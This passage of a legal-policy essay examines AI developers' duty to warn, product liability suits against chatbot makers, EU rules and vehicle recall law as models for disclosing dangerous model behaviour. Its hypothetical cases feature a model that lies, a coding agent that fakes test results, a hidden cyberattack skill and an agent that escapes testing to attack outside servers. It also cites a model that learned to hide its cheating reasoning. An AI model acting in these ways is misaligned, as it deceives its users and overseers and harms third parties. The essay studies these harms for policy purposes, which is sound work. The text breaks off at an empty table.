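The disclosure duties described so far give buyers the facts they need to decide whether to buy and at what price. The duty to warn requires a product maker to tell people about a danger so that they can avoid injury or property damage. It applies even if the maker has never said anything about safety. A developer that publishes only a price list tells no half-truths, but it may still have to pay if its coding agent injures someone.

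Injured people enforce this duty by suing, so a developer that hides a dangerous finding usually isn't liable until somebody gets hurt. The duty also covers only people a warning could help. It may require a message on a user's screen or a phone call to one company, but rarely a public announcement.

### What a warning has to do

Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. Even a well-designed, well-made drug is defective in this sense if its label omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. Sellers generally don't have to warn of obvious dangers.

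The faked work in case B mostly wastes time, but it could injure someone. Suppose a hospital programmer asks the agent to test software that calculates drug doses. The agent reports that every test passed, although it ran none of them, and a patient receives an overdose. The developer could have warned users, "This agent sometimes reports tests it did not run. Run the tests yourself before using its code where an error could injure someone." A programmer can act on that warning, but would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" that the agent may invent its test reports.

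Cases A and C are harder to warn about. In case A, a notice that the model may occasionally lie doesn't help an operator spot the lie. It helps only if the developer knows what triggers the lying, such as conflicting instructions, and can tell operators to avoid it. In case C, the danger is that a user will exploit the model's hidden skill at cyberattacks. Warning users would tell the dangerous ones what the model can do, and their victims might never see the notice. Better safeguards would protect those victims more than any warning.

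The injured person must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Many states presume that people heed warnings, but California courts have generally required plaintiffs to prove that the warning would have been heeded. If the hospital programmer had already ignored several specific warnings, one more probably would not have saved the patient.

### Warnings after the sale

Developers often learn of a problem when customers are already using the model. Section 10 of the Third Restatement says that a reasonable seller would issue a warning after the sale if four conditions are met:

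1. The seller is aware that the product could seriously endanger people or property, or ought to be aware of it.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A seller can have a duty to warn even if the product was not defective at the time of sale. Not every state accepts this rule. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court declined to require manufacturers to warn of hazards they first discovered after a product had left their control.

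AI developers can easily reach their own customers. International Harvester had to mail letters to its tractor owners, while an AI developer can show a notice to every account holder the same day. But the developer has no list of the people who downloaded a model's weights or who use the model inside another company's product. A developer that runs the model itself can also change or withdraw it, which may protect users better than a notice.

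The law is less settled on how hard a seller must look for risks after a sale. The Restatement's commentary says that constant monitoring is usually too burdensome to require, except for products such as prescription drugs. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI treated more like drugs, because new risks appear once a large and varied population begins to use a product. She argues that developers remain responsible for a model after release, even if they tested it beforehand and documented their efforts. The comparison is reasonable for a model running on its developer's own computers, where the developer can often see failures that the manufacturer of an ordinary household product could not. Privacy promises to customers may limit how much the developer can look at.

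The fourth condition requires weighing the harm a warning would prevent against the burden it would impose. Suppose that a million customers each give case B's agent 200 hard tasks a year. At a rate of 4%, they receive 8 million faked results. If one in 10 million of these causes a serious injury, there will be 0.8 serious injuries a year on average, and a warning that prevents half of them will prevent two every five years. Sending the notice costs almost nothing. The main burden is on customers, who have to check the agent's work. But on the figures used earlier, checking saves them more time than it takes when the agent fakes 4% of hard tasks, so the developer would have little excuse for not warning them.

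### Whether AI software is a product

Sections 2(c) and 10 apply to products. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. It also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, but it excludes services. For decades, courts treated software as a service and usually resolved disputes under the user agreement (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026).

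*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was an important departure. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it, and let her failure-to-warn claim go forward.

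The distinction between a defect and an idea is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the app, but a model's lies are both expression and behavior. When a coding agent falsely writes "all tests passed", the customer's complaint is that the tool skipped the work, which looks more like a defect than an idea. A chatbot that talks a user into a false belief is much harder to classify.

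Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. McWaters and Stubblefield read it as holding that the chatbot was a product. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, describes the question as still open. The judge accepted the product theory only for some claims and on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled before any ruling on the merits.

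Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment barred the suit, but the judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a model's output is speech. The free speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory on its case page. Law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

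Judges handling social media cases have also split over whether the platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge held that they were not, but allowed negligence claims. The same year, a federal judge in California examined the platforms' features individually and found some of the features comparable to tangible goods. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent.

The 2026 decisions in AI cases have done more to organize the litigation than to settle whether developers have a duty to warn. In February, a California court authorized a single judge to handle a group of suits against OpenAI, titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield see this as a sign that courts are embracing product claims, but the title is not a ruling on those claims, and Arnold & Porter noted that an earlier order in the same process did not address the merits. In April,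 according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit that includes a failure-to-warn claim. It had asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit while a seemingly related state case proceeded.

AI companies still dispute this. In May, Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over a Gemini chatbot user's suicide, arguing that the claims are really about the chatbot's output, not its design (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

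Plaintiffs can plead failure to warn as negligence, which covers services as well as products. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The complaints in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) each plead failure to warn both as negligence and as strict product liability. In *Garcia*, the judge found that the companies owed a duty of care if, as alleged, they had foreseeably created a risk that they could control. Most courts already judge product warnings by whether they were reasonable, so losing the argument that AI is a product would hurt a failure-to-warn claim less than a claim about a manufacturing defect.

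### *Raine* and OpenAI's internal record

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependency, contributed to his self-harm and lacked adequate safeguards. Their complaint shows how a company's internal warnings can be used as evidence against it.

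According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety staff wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used, but Sam Altman overruled them to launch ahead of Google. The Raines say this squeezed months of planned testing into a week. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

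If the staff did ask for more time, their request shows that OpenAI knew its testing was incomplete, but not that anyone knew of the danger Adam later faced. The request may still help the Raines prove negligence, since a reasonable company might have finished the tests or told parents what it had not checked. The flags are more specific, but a computer produced them, and OpenAI can argue that no employee knew about them. A jury may have little sympathy for a company that built software to detect a danger and then ignored the results.

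OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says he misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines will have to prove that a warning to Adam or his parents would have changed what happened. Arnold & Porter expects defendants in such cases to point to other causes, including existing mental health conditions.

In the complaint, the plaintiff can only allege what the company's records contain. If the suit survives the defendant's attempts to have it dismissed, it reaches discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. K&L Gates expects test results, monitoring signals and records of changes to the model to be central to discovery. For an AI developer, these records could include the log of the 12 lies in case A or the four fakes in case B. Arnold & Porter warns that internal documents without enough context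 often provoke punitive verdicts more than the design decisions themselves do, and advises companies to record why they made each safety decision.

*Raine* is now part of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. When Arnold & Porter reviewed it in February 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. The National Law Review reported in May that the proceeding combined 12 cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its flattering style affected users.

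### Lost money and lost data

Most victims of case B would have no failure-to-warn claim, because they lose only time and money. Courts call this pure economic loss, and product liability and negligence law usually don't cover it. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved away after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

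The same rule is also an obstacle for the freelancer who loses 87 hours a year to faked work. The freelancer may have a claim under consumer protection or contract law, but those laws have gaps too. If the agent deletes files, the result may depend on whether the court treats data as property.

Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid the rule. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI to recover what it spent dealing with meritless court filings prepared with ChatGPT. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, Nippon Life presents OpenAI as a professional service provider and accuses it of practicing law without a license. This avoids the product question, but a court would have to accept that a software company can practice law through its chatbot.

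### Strangers who never saw a warning

Product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the manufacturer, even though a warning could have helped the pedestrian only by making the driver more careful. In case D, the escaped model has no buyer or outside user, so there is nobody in the driver's position who could act on a warning and protect the company the model attacks.

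Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence can cover models that escape from internal tests and cause harm outside, but product liability cannot. Under another part of the Restatement, people whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or limit it. If case D's developer finds that its agent left a destructive program on a stranger's server, the developer should tell the server's owner at once. A private call can satisfy this duty because only one company needs the warning.

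Before the escape, the developer doesn't know which company to warn. It could announce that its agents might attack someone, but other companies could do little in response beyond their ordinary security work. Until then, a duty to contain the model is more useful than a duty to warn.

Even a known victim may have no claim if the agent caused no physical damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that the emails were not a trespass on Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired their operation. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without harming it, so that the owner has to spend heavily on investigation and security. The owner currently cannot recover those costs under negligence law.

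Federal hacking law may not fill the gap either. In an August 2026 ruling described by Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit said that when an AI agent is used to access a computer, the law treats a person, not the agent, as the one accessing it. It remains difficult to decide which person that is.

Misuse of a model can also hurt people who never used it. Plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the attacker. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The usual comparison is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect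 that person. Chatbot companies don't have patients, so courts would have to decide whether reading or storing a user's threats creates a similar duty.

### Warnings to a business customer

Many people use a model through another company's product and have no account with the developer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about an asbestos supplier that sold to a manufacturer, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by relying on the buyer to inform them. The reliance must be actual and reasonable, and the supplier must either warn the buyer or sell to one that already understands the danger.

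An AI developer could therefore send its finding to a large software company and reasonably expect that company to warn its own customers. But if the developer knew the company was not passing warnings on, as Harvester's dealers generally did not, it could no longer rely on the company to do so. A developer could require its business customers to display important warnings and check that they do.

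A supplier may also have to warn about what others do with its product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could be liable for not warning about asbestos parts that others added. Sharkey reasons from this case that the maker of an image generator might have to warn or add safeguards if it learns that others are adapting it to produce sexual images of children. The precedent is limited to maritime cases and to equipment that requires the dangerous part.

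Such claims can reach companies further up the supply chain. In *Garcia*, the judge also allowed claims against Google, citing allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google said it did not create, design or manage the app.

### Geistfeld on warnings and expectations

A detailed warning could also protect the developer. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, made this argument in July 2026. He starts from the rule on manufacturing defects. An airbag's design specifies when the bag should inflate, so an airbag that meets the specification is not defective just because a passenger gets hurt. Software developers often define a safety measure by its goal instead, such as "do not crash"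 or "filter harmful content". Every crash then departs from the design, and the developer is liable no matter how careful it was.

Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer that instructs its agent never to fake results would be liable for each faked result that injures someone, while a competitor that gave no such instruction could argue that its agent worked as designed.

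He proposes asking whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect, which he regards as the original basis of strict product liability. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of risk, so an injury alone would no longer prove a malfunction. Under this test, Case B's developer would have a good reason to publish its 4% figure, because a customer who knew it could hardly expect the agent to always be honest.

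The argument is attractive because it rewards candor, but a developer could warn about every imaginable failure and leave its model as dangerous as before. Courts have resisted this in other industries. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a warning did not necessarily excuse the maker of a garbage truck from adding a safety device. If case B's developer could cheaply stop most of the fakes, it should have to do so as well as warn about them. Warnings also may not reach bystanders, such as the hospital patient who never read one and still expects the correct dose.

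### Ramakrishnan on malfunctions

Ramakrishnan focuses on how hard it can be for victims to prove ordinary negligence. They have to show what the developer did carelessly, which may require an expert who understands how the model was trained. Many such experts have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

He proposes that a model's behavior should sometimes be enough to get a case to a jury. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, courts would treat this as a malfunction. The jury could infer carelessness without further evidence, but would not have to. A clear breach of what people expect from a safe model could have the same effect. Courts already draw similar inferences, such as when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient.

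A separate part of the proposal covers financial losses. Suppose an agent told to keep an online shop profitable defrauds a stranger. Under current negligence law, the developer owes the victim no duty. Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of an employee's fraud sue the employer for negligent supervision.

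The more a developer's care reduces the rate of a malfunction, the stronger the evidence of carelessness when one occurs. Suppose careful and careless developers are equally common and their agents do the same number of tasks. If careful developers' agents commit fraud in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and careless developers' agents in 10 of every 10,000, a given fraud has a 10 in 11 chance (about 91%) of coming from a careless developer. If the rates are 8 and 10 per 10,000, the chance is 10 in 18 (about 56%). The spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that cheating resembles the first case, but it is weaker evidence about rare, serious wrongs, which even a careful developer may not know how to make less frequent.

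Judges would also have to decide when a model's conduct is close enough to a human crime. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, and a model's intent is often unclear. Ramakrishnan partly avoids this problem by comparing the behavior to what a person with the necessary state of mind would have done. But a model that invents a test result because it has lost track of its work may write the same sentence as one hiding a failure, and a judge couldn't use the comparison to determine which of them is the malfunction.

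Both proposals would extend existing law. The new duty is the bolder of the two, because courts have long worried that liability for financial harm could become unlimited. Ramakrishnan himself warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks.

### The European Union's new directive

EU legislation has settled much of what US courts are still arguing about. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products, though a substantial modification can turn an existing model into a new product. Free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt.

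People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to property. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes. A hobbyist could sue if their agent pretended to back up family photographs and then deleted them, but a company that lost its customer database could not. The directive excludes pure economic loss, so it would not help most victims of case B or the company attacked in case D.

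Its rules on evidence matter most for internal findings. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, which could include test logs, within limits that protect trade secrets. US plaintiffs can already get such records in discovery, but many European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access. The developer gives the records to the court and the claimant and is not required to publish them.

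If a developer refuses to comply, courts must presume that its product was defective. They must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

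An internal finding can also deprive a developer of a legal defense. In most member states, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that had already recorded the behavior in its own tests would struggle to prove this. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that a model was safe at launch if the developer later failed to supply a safety update within its control.

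The EU gives warnings less weight than Geistfeld would. Courts consider instructions and labels when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, but the directive's preamble says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products mainly as goods, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

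### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for failing to warn, among other claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that state attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue. Companies that deploy someone else's model would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use contracts to unreasonably limit their liability.

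The bill would settle whether AI systems count as products, which OpenAI and Google still dispute. But disclosure would still depend on lawsuits over harm, so developers would have little more reason than they do today to publish findings about behavior that had not yet hurt anyone.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the session ends in January. On September 30, a bipartisan group of senators went further than the bill and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

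## What product recalls show

In ordinary product law, the closest thing to a duty to disclose an internal finding is the reporting requirement in recall law. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous defect must report it to a regulator within days, even if nobody has complained, whereas a lawsuit for failure to warn usually begins after an injury. The report may lead to a recall, a required or voluntary remedy for a product already sold, such as a repair, refund, withdrawal or software update.

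### The 24-hour report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers companies that make, distribute or sell consumer products. A company must report when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, which depends partly on how many products were sold. A company may therefore have to report a fault too rare to change any one buyer's decision if millions of people use the product.

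The company must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, which takes this to mean within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed. A company may have to report even if nobody has been hurt, and CPSC staff advise companies to report when in doubt.

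Under the agency's regulations, the time limit for reporting starts when the information reaches an employee who could be expected to see its significance. The CPSC normally allows five days for it to reach the person responsible for reporting. A company is also treated as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so it can't safely avoid the duty by leaving test records unread.

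A company has less to fear from reporting because it can do so without admitting a defect, and can even deny that there is one. The agency must also keep the report confidential unless it files a complaint over the hazard, reaches a settlement that provides a remedy, publishes a health or safety finding, or gets the company's consent. Many reports lead to no corrective action, and the public may never hear of them.

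If the CPSC decides after a hearing that a product presents a substantial hazard, it can order the company to notify the public and to offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund. Most companies agree to a recall without an order. The civil penalty for late reporting can reach $17.15 million for a related series of violations. In 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire.

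A company's own tests can lead to a product recall. In 2014 Nest Labs, which Google owned, found in testing that people might accidentally trigger a feature that let them silence its smoke alarm with a wave of the hand. Nobody had reported an incident, but Nest stopped selling the alarm and later recalled about 440,000 units. The remedy was a software update that switched the feature off.

### Five working days for vehicle defects

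The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the 1966 vehicle safety law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. International Harvester, the tractor company, asked for 15 days, according to a letter from NHTSA's Carter (1971), *FMVSR Interpretation*, but the limit is still five.

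A vehicle can be defective in its performance as well as in its parts. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. The government did not have to identify the engineering cause. This would matter for AI, since developers often can't explain why a model misbehaves. Under this test, the 12 staged lies in case A would not show a defect, because none happened in normal operation. The four fakes in case B might, but they would rarely relate to safety.

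After reporting, the manufacturer writes to the owners, normally within 60 days. It must repair or replace the vehicle or refund its price, and the remedy is free for vehicles up to 15 years old. If no remedy is ready, it sends one letter about the danger and another when the fix is available. NHTSA publishes the manufacturer's report, so the public learns of a vehicle defect much sooner than it learns of most reports to the CPSC.

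Both laws require disclosure from companies, but to a regulator first. They are a good model for requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous findings, but a weaker one for requiring them to publish those findings.

### Whether the laws cover a chatbot

The vehicle law covers vehicles and their equipment, including driving software, so it applies to an AI model that steers a car but not to an ordinary chatbot. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers "articles" for use in homes, schools, recreation and similar settings. A talking toy is an article, and bad software could make it defective, but it is doubtful whether a chatbot in a web browser is an article. Even if it is, the danger must be injury, illness or death. A chatbot that encourages self-harm might meet that condition, but a coding agent that fakes its work usually would not.

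The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, is broader and covers any item that consumers are likely to use, even if they get it free or as part of a service. Anyone assessing a product's safety must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and the preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products. But unlike the new Product Liability Directive, the regulation doesn't mention software sold on its own in its definition of a product, so whether it covers chatbots is arguable too.

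The regulation also requires manufacturers to tell consumers sooner. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem and inform both consumers and the authorities. In a recall, it must directly contact every affected customer it can identify and generally let them choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not use words like "voluntary" or "precautionary" that play down the risk. An AI developer with an email address for every subscriber could also contact them directly, so it would have little excuse for relying on a blog post.

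### General Motors and delay

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine, and the airbags then might not inflate in a crash.

In 2002 a General Motors engineer approved the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch although it did not meet the company's own specification. Around the car's launch in 2004, staff found that the engine could cut out on the road. They considered several fixes and rejected them, partly because of the cost. They classified the problem as a matter of customer convenience, since a driver could still steer and brake, and did not realize that the same fault could disable the airbags. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why only the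 older cars were failing.

General Motors later admitted that some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. It should have told NHTSA within five working days, but it did so in February 2014, about 20 months later. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and a compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million, then the maximum, and in 2015 it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Congress raised the maximum civil penalty to $105 million that year.

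For most of that decade, the deadline was useless because nobody had called the fault a safety defect. AI developers could make the same mistake. A team that classifies faked test reports as a "product quality" issue may never ask whether a hospital is relying on them. A manufacturer's duty also arises when it should have recognized the defect, but the authorities have to prove that afterward, and in this case they did so only after many people had died.

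### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, promptly reported its most serious crash but did not disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (a distance Quartz also gives) as it tried to pull over.

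Cruise met regulators the next day. Its staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and in some of the meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and The Drive connects the suspension to the withheld evidence. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

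Cruise's fines were small. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Losing its permission to operate was far more damaging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A regulator that receives an early report relies on the company's description because it has little else. If the developer in case D reported that its agent had "accessed an external server" but left out the damage, every word could be true and the report would still mislead. The threat to its permit hurt Cruise most, but an American AI developer would not face that threat because it needs no permit to run a model.

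### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed at least four recalls in 2026. No customer had to bring back a car, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can change the software or restrict where the cars drive.

Waymo began a recall after a single event, before it had a final fix. On April 20 one of its cars, with no one inside, slowed for a flooded stretch of road but did not stop. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted driving near flood-prone roads the same day and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA recorded the remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to amend its report once it had a remedy.

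The next recall took longer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that a safety committee began meeting on April 20 about cars that had driven into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Seven more cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco on May 18, and Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8. NHTSA dates the company's report June 12, within the five-day limit, but that limit began only with the board's decision, seven weeks after the committee started meeting. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents, so this delay was much less dangerous than General Motors'. It still shows that a short deadline does little to prevent delay when it runs from a company's own decision.

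All the affected cars had new software by June 29, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three came just after an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. The recall it filed on November 19 covered 4,488 vehicles and included no lasting fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

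Waymo had already finished updating its software when it filed a recall over cars that failed to follow hand signals at intersections, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A company must report a safety defect even if it has already repaired every car. NHTSA made this point to Tesla in 2021, when it asked why the company had not filed a recall for an update meant to help Autopilot detect emergency lights. AI developers often change their models and announce only some of the changes. Under a similar rule, they would have to report a dangerous fault even if they had already corrected it.

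The report also lets someone else check whether the fix worked. In late 2025, Waymo updated its cars because some had passed stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* shows that the update reached every affected car by November 17, two weeks before the company decided to file a recall. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

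*AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm report from MoFo Tech, argues that liability rules for static products don't easily fit AI systems that change after release. Recall reporting has worked better for such systems. Waymo identifies the recalled product by its software and driving abilities, and can file another report when the replacement fails.

Vehicle recall law requires notice to owners, a rule that would work badly for AI. Waymo sent no recall letters because it owns the recalled cars itself. Most people who use a leading AI model are like Waymo's passengers, since the system they use runs on the developer's computers. An AI recall statute that copied the vehicle law word for word might leave them without any notice.

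### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-known withdrawal of an AI model took less than a week and involved no recall law. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

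Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Section 15(b) probably would not have required OpenAI to report its testers' unease, even if the law covered chatbots, because a feeling that a model is slightly off hardly supports the conclusion that it could seriously injure someone. The evidence from the weekend was stronger, and a 24-hour rule might then have required a report. OpenAI acted nearly that fast without such a rule and published its explanation on May 2. But it had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to explain the known limitations of future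 updates and to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release.

Rolling back an update makes a model only as safe as its earlier version. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update. His parents are suing OpenAI, and the version it restored was presumably close to the one they blame for his death. Withdrawing a model can also upset the people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

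### The attorneys general's request

In December 2025, the Connecticut Attorney General announced a joint letter from 42 attorneys general to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (*Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The attorneys general asked the companies to use well-documented recall procedures if they "cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs", and cited the CPSC's recall checklist for ordinary consumer products as an example (Attorneys General, 2025).

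In the letter, the attorneys general also asked companies to keep a public log of incidents, publish safety test results before each release, and directly notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. They gave the companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to these changes. A letter cannot create a legal duty, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing state laws.

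The letter's definitions are broad. A "delusional output" is one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which includes a coding agent's false claim to have run tests. But the request for recalls covers only dangerous outputs, and the letter doesn't say who would decide whether an output is dangerous or how quickly a company would have to act.

### What a developer could recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore the previous version for everyone in a day, as OpenAI did. It can also restrict what the model does, as Nest and Waymo did with their products. For example, it might block a coding agent from marking a task as finished until a separate program has run the tests.

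Neither step repairs work the model has already done. A car with a new ignition switch is safe to drive, but code that an agent faked in March stays in the customer's software after the developer replaces the agent in April. Past users therefore need to know which dates and tasks to check, which the developer's records will sometimes show. A post-sale warning can give users much of this information without a recall.

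If a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can remove its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies that people have already made. The Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open-source model. Car recalls are also incomplete, since many owners never bring in their vehicles. The remaining copies matter most when users want the defect. Programmers who downloaded case B's agent would probably welcome a more honest version. In case C, someone who wants help with a cyberattack has good reason to keep the old weights, and might learn from a public recall notice which model to look for.

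### Case B without a repair

Suppose the developer in case B has no reliable way to stop its agent from faking 4% of hard tasks. Retraining might help, but it could also make the fakes harder to detect. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide the reasoning and kept cheating.

The developer could bring back its previous agent. If that agent faked more of its work, a rollback would be pointless. The choice is harder if the older agent fakes less work but is also less capable. Suppose that of the 200 hard tasks a programmer assigns in a year, the current agent completes 172, fakes 8 and admits failure on 20, while the previous agent would complete 120, fake 2 and admit failure on 78. Checking and faked work take up as much of the programmer's time as in the earlier example, and each admitted failure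 takes up one hour.

| What happens | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|
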